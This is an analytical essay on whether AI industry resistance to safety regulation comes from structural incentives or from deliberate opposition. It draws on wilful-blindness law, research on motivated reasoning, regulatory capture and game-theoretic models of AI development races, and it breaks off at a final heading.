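# Structural incentives and deliberate opposition as explanations of AI industry resistance to safety measures

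## What does each explanation claim?

AI companies, their investors and their trade groups have opposed, weakened or delayed many measures meant to make artificial intelligence safer. A safety measure is any law, public company commitment or working practice, such as testing a model before release, intended to reduce serious harm from AI systems. Resistance means openly opposing such a measure, trying to weaken or delay it, or failing to carry it out. Observers explain resistance in two broad ways. The structural explanation is that competition, investors, costs and law push whoever runs an AI company toward resistance, even if nobody wants to harm safety. The other explanation is that some people deliberately plan to defeat safety measures, in some cases knowing that the measures would reduce risk.

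Both explanations are easier to judge against a single example. Suppose that a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, lobbies Washington to block a testing requirement. The requirement resembles a real proposal. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan (2026), said that Senate negotiators were debating whether the commerce secretary should have the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions and to send government auditors to test companies' products. At least four motives could lie behind the lobbying.

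The executives may believe that the tests would catch dangerous models, but fear that a competitor not covered by the law will release first while they wait for the auditors. They are then in a competitive trap, where the company would prefer more safety but would fall behind unless its rivals did the same. Or they may be indifferent, having lobbied against the tests because of the expense without considering whether the tests would prevent harm. They may also sincerely disagree, having thought about the tests and concluded that the danger is remote, or that the tests would do harm by delaying useful products. Finally, they may be deliberately undermining the tests, opposing them despite believing that they would reduce a serious risk, perhaps because a bad result would stop a profitable release. Deliberate undermining also covers people who knowingly mislead others about a measure, whatever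 they think of the risk.

Two questions separate the four motives. Did the decision-makers believe that the measure would reduce serious risk? And what did they aim at?

| Motive | Did they believe the measure would reduce serious risk? | What did they aim at? | Would they still resist if the rule bound every rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive trap | Yes | Keeping pace with rivals who skip the measure | No |
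| Indifference | They gave the matter no weight | Avoiding cost | Yes, while resisting costs less than complying |
| Sincere disagreement | No | Stopping a policy they think useless or harmful | Yes, until evidence changes their minds |
| Deliberate undermining | Yes, or they knowingly misled others about it | Defeating or weakening the measure | Yes |

The trap and deliberate undermining are similar in that people fight a measure they think would work. They differ only in aim, and the last column gives a practical test of it. A company in a pure trap should welcome a rule that binds all its rivals, because the rule would free it from the trap. The trap can therefore explain lobbying against a testing law only if the law misses important competitors or the executives doubt it will be enforced. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött*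 (2026) reports a remark that fits the trap: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, told the BBC that the company wanted more government involvement so that it could ease off the accelerator and also brake.

Companies risk little by making such statements, however, when no universal rule is close to passing. In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, the journalist Lovely recalls the California state senator Scott Wiener saying that, in an earlier fight over net neutrality, telecoms companies insisted that the matter belonged to Congress while making it impossible for Congress to act.

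### Why "structural or deliberate" is too coarse

Lobbying is always deliberate, because somebody decides to do it, pays for it and tells the lobbyists what to ask for. The company's opposition is therefore deliberate in all four versions of the example, and proof that it planned its campaign doesn't help distinguish between them. Structural incentives also affect the company in all four. The cost of testing puts pressure on the trapped company and the indifferent one, gives the underminer something to protect, and may have shaped the sincere opponent's beliefs.

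The two explanations disagree mainly about motive and about what companies would have done under different incentives. The structural explanation is more plausible if a new chief executive with different values would have sent the same lobbyists. It becomes less plausible if the same executives would have sent them even when the rules bound every rival and the tests cost almost nothing.

### Wilful blindness and motivated reasoning

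Some decision-makers suspect what the tests would find and avoid finding out. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and it falls between indifference and deliberate undermining. The US Supreme Court set out its limits in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer that had no US patent markings because it was made for a foreign market. Pentalpha copied all but the cosmetic features, then hired an attorney to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He didn't find SEB's patent. The Court still held Pentalpha liable because the evidence was enough to show knowledge through wilful blindness.

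The doctrine requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent one should have known of the risk but did not. The Court held that deliberate indifference to a known risk was not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court took the doctrine from criminal law and had never before held that it could substitute for actual knowledge. Blackman's *Willful Blindness and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) quotes the Court's explanation of the doctrine's rationale, which is that people who shield themselves from clear evidence of critical facts are as culpable as people who know those facts.

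A patent ruling's two-part test for wilful blindness also applies well to lobbying, though the ruling does not make lobbying unlawful. One part of the test is a deliberate act to avoid learning facts. A campaign against a testing requirement can be such an act, because testing is a way of learning facts. The other part, that the executives thought a bad result highly probable, is harder to show. It excludes executives who never considered the matter, who are indifferent, and those who saw some risk and went ahead, who are reckless.

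Motivated reasoning blurs the boundary between structural pressure and sincere disagreement. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes people who want an accurate answer from people who want a particular one. The second group search their memories for beliefs and rules that favour the conclusion they want, and assemble them into a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, and so keep what Kunda, following earlier researchers, calls an "illusion of objectivity". But they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find evidence for it, and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong.

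Evidence about catastrophic AI risk is incomplete and disputed, so an executive with a large shareholding can easily find support for the comforting view that the risk is low. The executive would believe this sincerely, but sincerity would not rule out financial incentives as the reason for the belief.

The diagnosis of motivated reasoning is also easy to abuse. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s argued that every experiment on the subject could be explained without it, since people might draw self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Similarly, an executive who thinks AI risk is small may have thought so long before there was money in AI, and joined the industry partly for that reason. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the researcher Dan Kahan points to findings that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning,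 and warns against seeing it only in people who disagree with us. Researchers whose grants depend on AI risk being large are open to the same suspicion as executives whose shares would lose value if it were.

### A person, a company, an industry

Beliefs and aims are easier to attribute to people than to companies. *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (Savage and McCrary, 2012) describes two theories that US prosecutors use when they want to avoid having to prove knowledge. The "collective knowledge" doctrine adds together what separate employees know. The "responsible corporate officer" doctrine allows jail time for officers who did not know of any wrongdoing.

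Suppose the company's safety team has watched a model fail a dangerous-capability test, while its policy staff, who have never seen the result, tell senators that such tests reveal nothing. If both teams' knowledge is attributed to the company, then the company has misled the Senate, though no individual has lied. A charge of deliberate undermining also requires either that the people who directed the lobbying knew of the result or that somebody arranged for them not to hear of it, which would again be wilful blindness.

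Ya Libnan reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Even if he is right, we can't infer from his remark what the executives who direct lobbying think of a testing rule. A person can consistently believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that a given rule would not help.

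An industry can be said to act with intent only if something joins its companies together, such as a trade group acting on agreed instructions or a shared political fund. Ten companies that lobby against the same rule may be reacting separately to the same cost. A policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warned against treating industry as monolithic, since companies enter policy debates with different motivations.

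Resisting outside rules also differs from failing to keep a company's own promises. Fighting a law takes a decision and a budget, whereas a promise can lapse because nobody assigned staff to it. The trap fits broken promises better than it fits lobbying, because a voluntary commitment binds only the company that made it. Sincere disagreement fits broken promises less well than it fits lobbying, because the company chose the promise and has to explain what changed its mind. Lovely, who describes compliance with the industry's voluntary commitments as less than perfect, writes that if building powerful systems unsafely is faster or cheaper, "that's what racing actors will do".

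### Regulatory capture

Much of the argument about AI lobbying uses the term regulatory capture, which means that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues count a case as capture only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers brought it about. Some industry influence is useful, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Nearly every successful lobbying campaign is capture under that definition, so the narrower one is more useful here.

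Regulatory capture can lead to stricter rules as well as weaker ones. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 model, established companies support demanding requirements, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI incumbents can use rules in this way to raise their rivals' costs and gain market share. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024. Most of the experts worried instead about weak regulation or none, but most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

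Neither condition depends on motive. A company that sincerely thinks a testing law is foolish can talk legislators out of it and leave the public worse off, and a company that sets out to defeat a law it knows to be good may fail. A finding of capture therefore cannot prove deliberate undermining. A company's support for regulation does not prove good faith either. Anthropic's draft federal bill would mandate testing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The company's head of federal affairs defends the bill's limits on state law as a concession made in exchange for a stronger national standard. The commentator Zvi replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft offered no such standard.

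### Who holds which view

Few writers hold a purely structural view. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, comes close in Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). She doubts that anyone will address the risks without interventions that change companies' incentives to test and to fix problems. Lovely combines both accounts. He blames the industry in his title and describes companies and friendly members of Congress working to stop a California bill, but he attributes the failure of self-regulation to a race that rewards companies for building unsafely. The two claims are compatible, since a race can give companies a motive to organise a campaign.

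Other writers treat organised opposition as the main explanation. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a self-described member of the AI safety community, argues that quarrels between advocates distract from technology companies' drive to avoid regulation altogether. It cites findings that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. That figure measures access to legislators, which any of the four motives would lead a company to seek.

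*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to classify the conduct of industry and government. It sorts this conduct into 27 mechanisms of capture, notes parallels with tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The count is less reliable than it may appear. The researchers drew a quarter of the articles from a pool they had selected for its coverage of capture. Each article had two annotators, who worked separately and then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The paper states that its results do not show causal effects. Its categories also mix motives: "undermining risks/harms" includes disregarding, hiding and minimising risks, which could reflect indifference, deliberate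 undermining and sincere disagreement respectively.

People in the industry say that the measures are bad policy. Transformer reports that the IBM lobbyist Chris Padilla warned of "regulatory over-reach", and that Nick Clegg of Meta wanted attention on current problems, such as detecting AI-generated content, rather than "speculative future risks". An industry lobbyist told Lovely that airlines already have established best practices, whereas AI is evolving rapidly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more fully against a central regulator. It says that AI companies could gain great power over the regulator, through a process that "need not be a corrupt one", and that AI also threatens entrenched interests in education, healthcare, finance and law. These arguments deserve an answer on their merits even when the speaker profits from them,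 because an interested party can be right and proof of a motive doesn't show whether a test works.

### From diagnosis to remedy

The answer matters because each motive calls for a different response. A trap calls for a rule that binds every company, including the rivals each one fears. Indifference calls for liability and penalties that make neglecting safety expensive. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of ethics work inside technology companies, observes that legal and financial liability in privacy and civil rights turned "nice to have" practices into "must haves". Deliberate undermining calls for disclosure of who paid for what and who knew what, with sanctions for deceiving the public or officials. Birhane and colleagues recommend more transparency in rule-making and declarations of conflicts of interest. Sincere disagreement calls for better evidence and officials with enough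 expertise to weigh it themselves.

Misdiagnosing the cause of resistance can do damage. Penalties that fall on a company trapped by competition but spare its rivals increase the pressure on it. Sanctions against honest critics would deprive regulators of technical advice they need, and more evidence will not move people who already accept it and want the measure gone. For motivated reasoners, timing matters. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others reasoned with less bias, but only if they learned this before seeing the information. If the finding carries over to companies, an outside review should do more good if it is announced before a company runs its tests than after the results are in.

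The remedies also depend on one another. A rule that binds every company would free a trapped one to adopt safety measures and, if it carried penalties, would give an indifferent one a reason to do so. But a legislature must first pass the rule, and a few determined underminers may be able to block it even if most of the industry would accept it.

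## How could incentives alone produce resistance?

In a hypothetical race, two firms are trying to build the same powerful AI system, and both are run by people who would hate to see it hurt anyone. Each firm can be careful, testing thoroughly and releasing late, or fast. The winner takes a prize worth 100. A fast firm has an 80% chance of beating a careful one, and if both firms make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. Speed also raises the probability of a catastrophe, from 5% if neither firm is fast to 15% if one is and 25% if both are. If a catastrophe happens, each firm loses 200, whichever of them caused it.

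A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by 100, minus the chance of catastrophe multiplied by 200. If both firms are careful, each gets 50 − 10 = 40. If only one is fast, it gets 80 − 30 = 50 and its careful rival gets 20 − 30 = −10. If both are fast, each gets 50 − 50 = 0.

| This firm's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| This firm is careful | 40 | −10 |
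| This firm is fast | 50 | 0 |

A firm gets 10 more by rushing than by taking care, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore rush and get 0, although each would prefer the 40 it would get if both took care. Game theorists call this competitive trap a prisoner's dilemma.

The trap depends on how much each firm would lose in a catastrophe. Rushing raises a firm's expected prize by 30 and the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, so a firm gains by rushing as long as that loss is less than 300. Above 300, the firm would be careful even if its rival were not.

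### Which rules should the firms support?

Suppose a legislature proposes a rule that forces firms to be careful and costs 5 to obey. Whether a firm gains from the rule depends on which firms it binds and how the firm counts a catastrophe.

| | Payoff to a firm that counts a loss of 200 | Payoff to a firm that counts no loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, both firms fast | 0 | 50 |
| Rule binds both firms | 35 | 45 |
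| Rule binds this firm only | −15 | 15 |
| Rule binds the rival only | 50 | 80 |

The game yields three predictions. A trapped firm should support a rule that binds both firms, because its payoff would rise from 0 to 35. It should oppose a rule that binds it alone, because its payoff would fall from 0 to −15. A firm that counts no loss from catastrophe should oppose even the rule that binds both, because its payoff would fall from 50 to 45. Both kinds of firm would welcome a rule that binds only the rival, so we can't tell whether a firm is concerned about safety from its support for restricting other companies.

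Doubts about enforcement complicate the first prediction. If a trapped firm expects to obey the rule but isn't sure its rival will, it gains 35 if the rival obeys and loses 15 if the rival doesn't. It should support the rule only if it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to obey. A trapped firm can therefore oppose a rule that is uniform on paper, though it should then ask for stronger enforcement.

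A firm might leave possible harm out of its calculations because it is indifferent, because it sincerely doubts the danger, or because its executives accept that the danger is real but expect strangers to bear the harm. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, and the firm opposes the same rule. Only in the third case is it deliberately undermining the rule, and ordinary profit-seeking is enough to motivate that.

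The firm can oppose the uniform rule even if it takes some account of the loss. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points and obeying it costs 5, so the firm opposes it whenever it puts its own loss from a catastrophe at less than 25. The trap therefore covers firms that put that loss between 25 and 300.

### The race in published models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a richer version of this game. Each of several teams has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is one minus the winning team's safety level. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers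 a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest capability a team can have, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If all teams can see one another's capabilities, those figures rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

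If enmity is zero, meaning that no team minds another team winning, and capabilities are unknown, every team takes full precautions. The structure of a race therefore has no effect unless somebody wants to win, but wanting to win is an ordinary ambition and doesn't require hostility to safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is smaller than a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

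Dziuda explained this result in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. Firms race "because other firms are racing", she said, and a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The two-firm game gives the same result if the loss from a catastrophe is 240 instead of 200. Two fast firms then get −10 each, but a firm that became careful while its rival stayed fast would get −16. A firm that left the market would get −36, because it would give up the prize and still face a 15% risk of catastrophe from its rival.

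This result offers one explanation for why AI executives warn about their own products while spending billions on them. The model also supports the first prediction about rules. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, and not necessarily out of public spirit.

The model also gives firms some honest grounds for opposing particular measures. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. A company in such a market that opposes a restriction on computing power could be right that it would do harm.

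In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) treats safety as restrictions that each player puts on its own technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but loosening them past an unknown threshold destroys every player. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a player with tighter ones gives up strength without making anyone safer. All the players therefore loosen theirs to match.

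The firm that values winning most relative to surviving alone determines how much restraint can last. It is the most tempted to loosen its restrictions, and if it does, the others follow. A single reckless firm can thus set the level of risk for a whole industry, and its owners' motives become a structural pressure on every other firm. An executive who blames the race may be describing that pressure accurately, even though it results from someone else's choice.

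Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, look at the timing of releases. Two firms can either deploy a possibly unsafe system at once or test it privately and deploy later. A firm that deploys early gains market share if its rival waits, so both may deploy early even if they would make more money together by waiting. This is more likely when their technologies are similar. If one firm's system proves safe, its rival's probably will too, and an early start is worth more against a rival that would otherwise take half the market. But when private tests are poor, a firm may wait to see whether a rival's deployed system proves safe, so a delayed release is weak evidence that a company is cautious.

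### How strong is the pull of the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from firms' disregard of the risk they impose on others. In his model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

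In Gan's model, the racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Gan chose the rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff and left out everyone else's losses, so the labs themselves would be better off under it.

He then asks how much risk a one-month delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. He measures risk as hazard, a running total that determines the probability of catastrophe. Removing 0.25% of hazard is enough for the industry as a whole, but a racing lab requires 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 arise because delaying gives a lab's rivals a better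 chance of winning the prize.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are poor evidence about real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the pull of the prize until the labs in his model raced at the speed he had assumed, so the 7.5 points measure how strong the pull would have to be to explain such a race. The split also depends on the order of the calculation. The contest accounts for about 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only about 39% if he first makes each lab count all of its own hazard.

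His model also separates rules about safety from rules about speed. Forcing every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs respond by racing harder. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If he is right, a company can sign it without giving up any advantage in the race, so signing is weak evidence of how the company would treat a rule that slowed it down.

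The published models disagree about whether one firm can slow the race on its own. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly causes its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value and speed up if it is small. Either way, one lab's restraint removes much less risk than a rule that applies to every lab. Gan's model supports a company's claim that competition prevents it from slowing down alone, but the claim is less convincing if its rivals would follow.

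### Why the models disagree about the number of firms

Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in some of these models and less dangerous in others, mainly because the models differ in their assumptions about what an additional firm would change.

| Model | What another firm changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team is less likely to win, and only the winner's precautions matter | Usually more risk |
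| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms share a fixed pool of resources | More risk |
| Polborn | A small gain in strength is less likely to decide the contest | Less risk beyond two firms, if the prize is worth no more than survival |
| Gan | Each lab counts a smaller share of its own hazard, or brings extra hazard with it | More risk in the cases he calculates |

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a losing team's carelessness harms nobody, because the loser never finishes its AI. With n equal teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning, so as n grows, a team is less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts. When capabilities are unknown, a shortcut still improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount, so adding teams leads to more shortcuts.

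In Polborn's model, every player ends up with a working product, and any of those products can kill everyone. Adding players reduces a player's benefit from being reckless but not the harm it risks to itself, because a catastrophe kills it however many others die. The gain from a small increase in strength is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten.

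In Polborn's worked example, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the contest strongly favours the strongest player. His formula then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Every player being completely reckless is also always an equilibrium, because no player can lower the risk if it alone shows restraint.

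Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception, in which more teams make disaster less likely. It arises when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than shortcuts. Only weak teams then take risks, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ equal to 6, their formula gives a 2% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five.

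The result of Gan's model depends on how he counts hazard. His main version keeps the industry's total hazard the same at any given speed and divides it among the labs, so each lab counts a smaller share when another joins. Capability research then rises from 11% of computing power with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

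Whether a merger between AI companies would make the race safer therefore depends on facts that the models assume, such as whether a losing company's system can still cause a catastrophe. An executive can't show that competitive pressure is strong just by pointing to a crowded market. By Polborn's reasoning, a company with one close rival is under more pressure than a company with nine.

### Do people behave this way?

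*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified AI race. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

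The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. People made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then explored the data and found that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. This pattern held across several statistical models of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

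The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices when both sides had just played safe, but the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance, so both findings need a new experiment to confirm them. Also, only the player who made an unsafe choice bore its risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm other people. Still, participants copied an opponent's unsafe choices even though they had no stake in an AI company and no reason to dislike safety.

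### When incentives favour safety

Each firm in the two-firm game chooses only once, but real companies can watch each other and adjust, which can make restraint profitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

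If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that respond to the firms' current positions. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint can be equilibria, and at high levels only restraint can. Each firm knows that its rival also has something to lose, and the leader can pause when going further would endanger its own profits. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that abandons it can then build a large lead before its rival notices.

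Secrecy has the opposite effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the danger is lowest if nobody knows anyone's capability. Their teams choose a safety level once, so a leader can use information only to work out how little safety it can keep and still win. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, firms can use information to respond when a rival speeds up. The second model better fits a long contest between well-known companies. It implies that a law requiring disclosure of internal capabilities would help trapped firms, and that a trapped firm should want such a law if it covers its rivals.

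*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with simpler arithmetic. It compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. If the rival pauses, a player that builds alone gains W if the system is safe and loses D if it is not. A player that also pauses gets zero. Pausing is the better choice once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

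Above the threshold the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect if it expects the other to defect. An agreement to pause then needs verification more than punishment, since neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. The two-firm game never becomes a stag hunt, because each fast firm adds the same ten points of risk whatever its rival does, and a careful firm still competes for the prize. Which game real companies are playing depends on the size of the danger. Executives who say that the danger is enormous and that it is a reason to keep racing should explain why they don't trust their rivals to pause, or why they wouldn't pause even if their rivals did.

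Business customers can also make safety profitable for AI companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice, the agency bears the loss. Agencies therefore spend money on safety themselves and will pay the supplier more for a safer model.

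In this model, competition leads each agency to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits, because having fewer accidents lowers its costs and increases its market share. But the supplier may invest too little, because its spending benefits every agency and it recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains over fees.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. This limits how far the result applies to the race models, but it also suggests which safety measures companies will resist. A travel agency pays for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it. It has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help somebody build a weapon, because that would mostly protect people who aren't its customers. Incentives should therefore lead AI companies to keep the safety measures that buyers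 notice and resist the ones that mainly protect everyone else.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard has no effect if it is below the level of safety the market already provides. Companies should have no financial reason to fight such a standard, except the cost of proving they meet it. If they fight it hard anyway, something other than the cost of safety must explain their resistance. A very strict standard reduces profits and may drive the supplier out of the market, so some warnings that a safety law would force companies to withdraw products could be accurate.

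### How incentives shape intentions

In these games the firms' goals never change. Over several years, however, incentives also affect which firms exist, who runs them and what those people believe.

Investors and the companies that supply computing power have reason to back firms that keep up with their competitors. Suppose the careful firm and the fast firm from the two-firm game compete repeatedly, and every three rounds investors renew a firm's funding only if it has won at least one of those rounds. The careful firm wins each round with probability 0.2, so its chance of renewal is 49%, compared with over 99% for the fast firm. After nine rounds and three funding decisions, the careful firm has a 12% chance of still being in business and the fast firm has a 98% chance. Across many such pairs, most of the surviving firms would be fast, even if nobody at any firm changed their mind and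 investors never asked about safety.

Boards can select leaders in the same way. Suppose a board is choosing between two candidates for chief executive. Avery believes the risks are as high as in the game, while Blake thinks they are a tenth as high. Either would rush if appointed, because rushing is the better strategy at both levels of risk. But Blake can sincerely reassure investors and is less likely to halt a launch or resign over one, so the board may prefer Blake without discussing safety.

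The two candidates would disagree about the uniform rule. Avery expects a gain of 35 from it. Blake expects 45 from the race and 44 under the rule, and so opposes it. By appointing Blake, the board has turned a company that would have supported the rule into one that will sincerely oppose it. Some of this selection happens before there is a board, because people who think a technology may kill everyone are less likely to found a company to build it.

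Motivated reasoning can also lead Avery to oppose the uniform rule, as Blake does. Someone who rushes every day while believing in a 25% risk of catastrophe has a strong motive to conclude that the risk is smaller. In the game, Avery would oppose the rule only if Avery's risk estimates fell to less than an eighth of their original level, which would put the risk with two fast firms at about 3%. Kunda found that motivated reasoners still need some evidence, so such a large change is more likely where no test can settle the question.

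Executives usually leave lobbying to policy staff, outside lobbyists and trade groups. Suppose a company judges its lobbyists by how much they reduce the cost of new rules. The uniform rule in the game costs the company 5 and brings it 40 by ending the race. The lobbyists count the 5 because it appears in a budget, but have no reason to count the 40. They block the rule and report a success, though the company is 35 worse off than it would have been under the rule.

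Trade groups represent companies with different interests. A trapped member and a member that counts no loss from catastrophe disagree about the uniform rule, but both would like cheaper compliance. Opposing costs is therefore the easiest position for the group to agree on, and the trapped member's fees may help pay for a campaign against a rule it needs.

Delegation excuses executives only while they don't know what is being done on their behalf. A chief executive who wants a uniform rule can tell the company's lobbyists to support it and can object when a trade group attacks it. Either step would set the company back less than slowing down its research, and neither would help a rival get ahead. If executives know about a campaign against the rule and let it continue, competition doesn't explain their choice.

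### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

In a strong version of the structural explanation, competition removes every company that doesn't maximise profit. If so, the values of individual executives hardly matter, because any executive who put something else ahead of profit would soon be out of business.

The games don't support so strong a claim. Competition selects for speed, whatever the motive. In the two-firm game, a firm that counts a loss of 200 behaves like one that counts no loss, so investors who reward winners can't tell them apart. A company might race for money, for fame or because its founders think a rival would handle the technology worse, and it would survive equally well in each case. The teams in Racing to the Precipice want a successful and profitable project, but at any enmity below 1 they also place some value on a rival's success. A lab with a wealthy parent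 company or donor can also survive losing rounds that would bankrupt a start-up.

Profit-maximising firms don't always race, either. The firms Fudenberg and Koh study care only about profit, but they restrain themselves if the hazard is high enough. In the market Tsoy describes, firms that neglect safety lose money.

Not every delay puts a firm out of the race, either. Under Gan's formula, a lab that finishes a month after two equal rivals has about a 32% chance of winning, down from 33%. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins only 55% of the time. These figures depend on a pull that Gan fitted to an assumed speed, and delay might hurt a lab more in a real market. But unless it does, a few extra weeks of testing would barely reduce a company's chance of winning, and an executive who cancels them is choosing to avoid a small disadvantage.

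Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who also lead frontier companies, voiced support. Their statements are consistent with the trap, but also with the suspicion of critics, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, that government intervention would mostly protect established firms from newcomers. Under either interpretation, these leaders' position at the frontier doesn't show that they want only profit.

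Only a narrower version of the claim holds. A company that falls far behind loses its influence, so executives at frontier companies can't act freely on their values when doing so would cause a long delay. They have much more freedom over smaller delays, what they tell the public and which laws they oppose, so their values should show most clearly in those decisions.

### One causal chain

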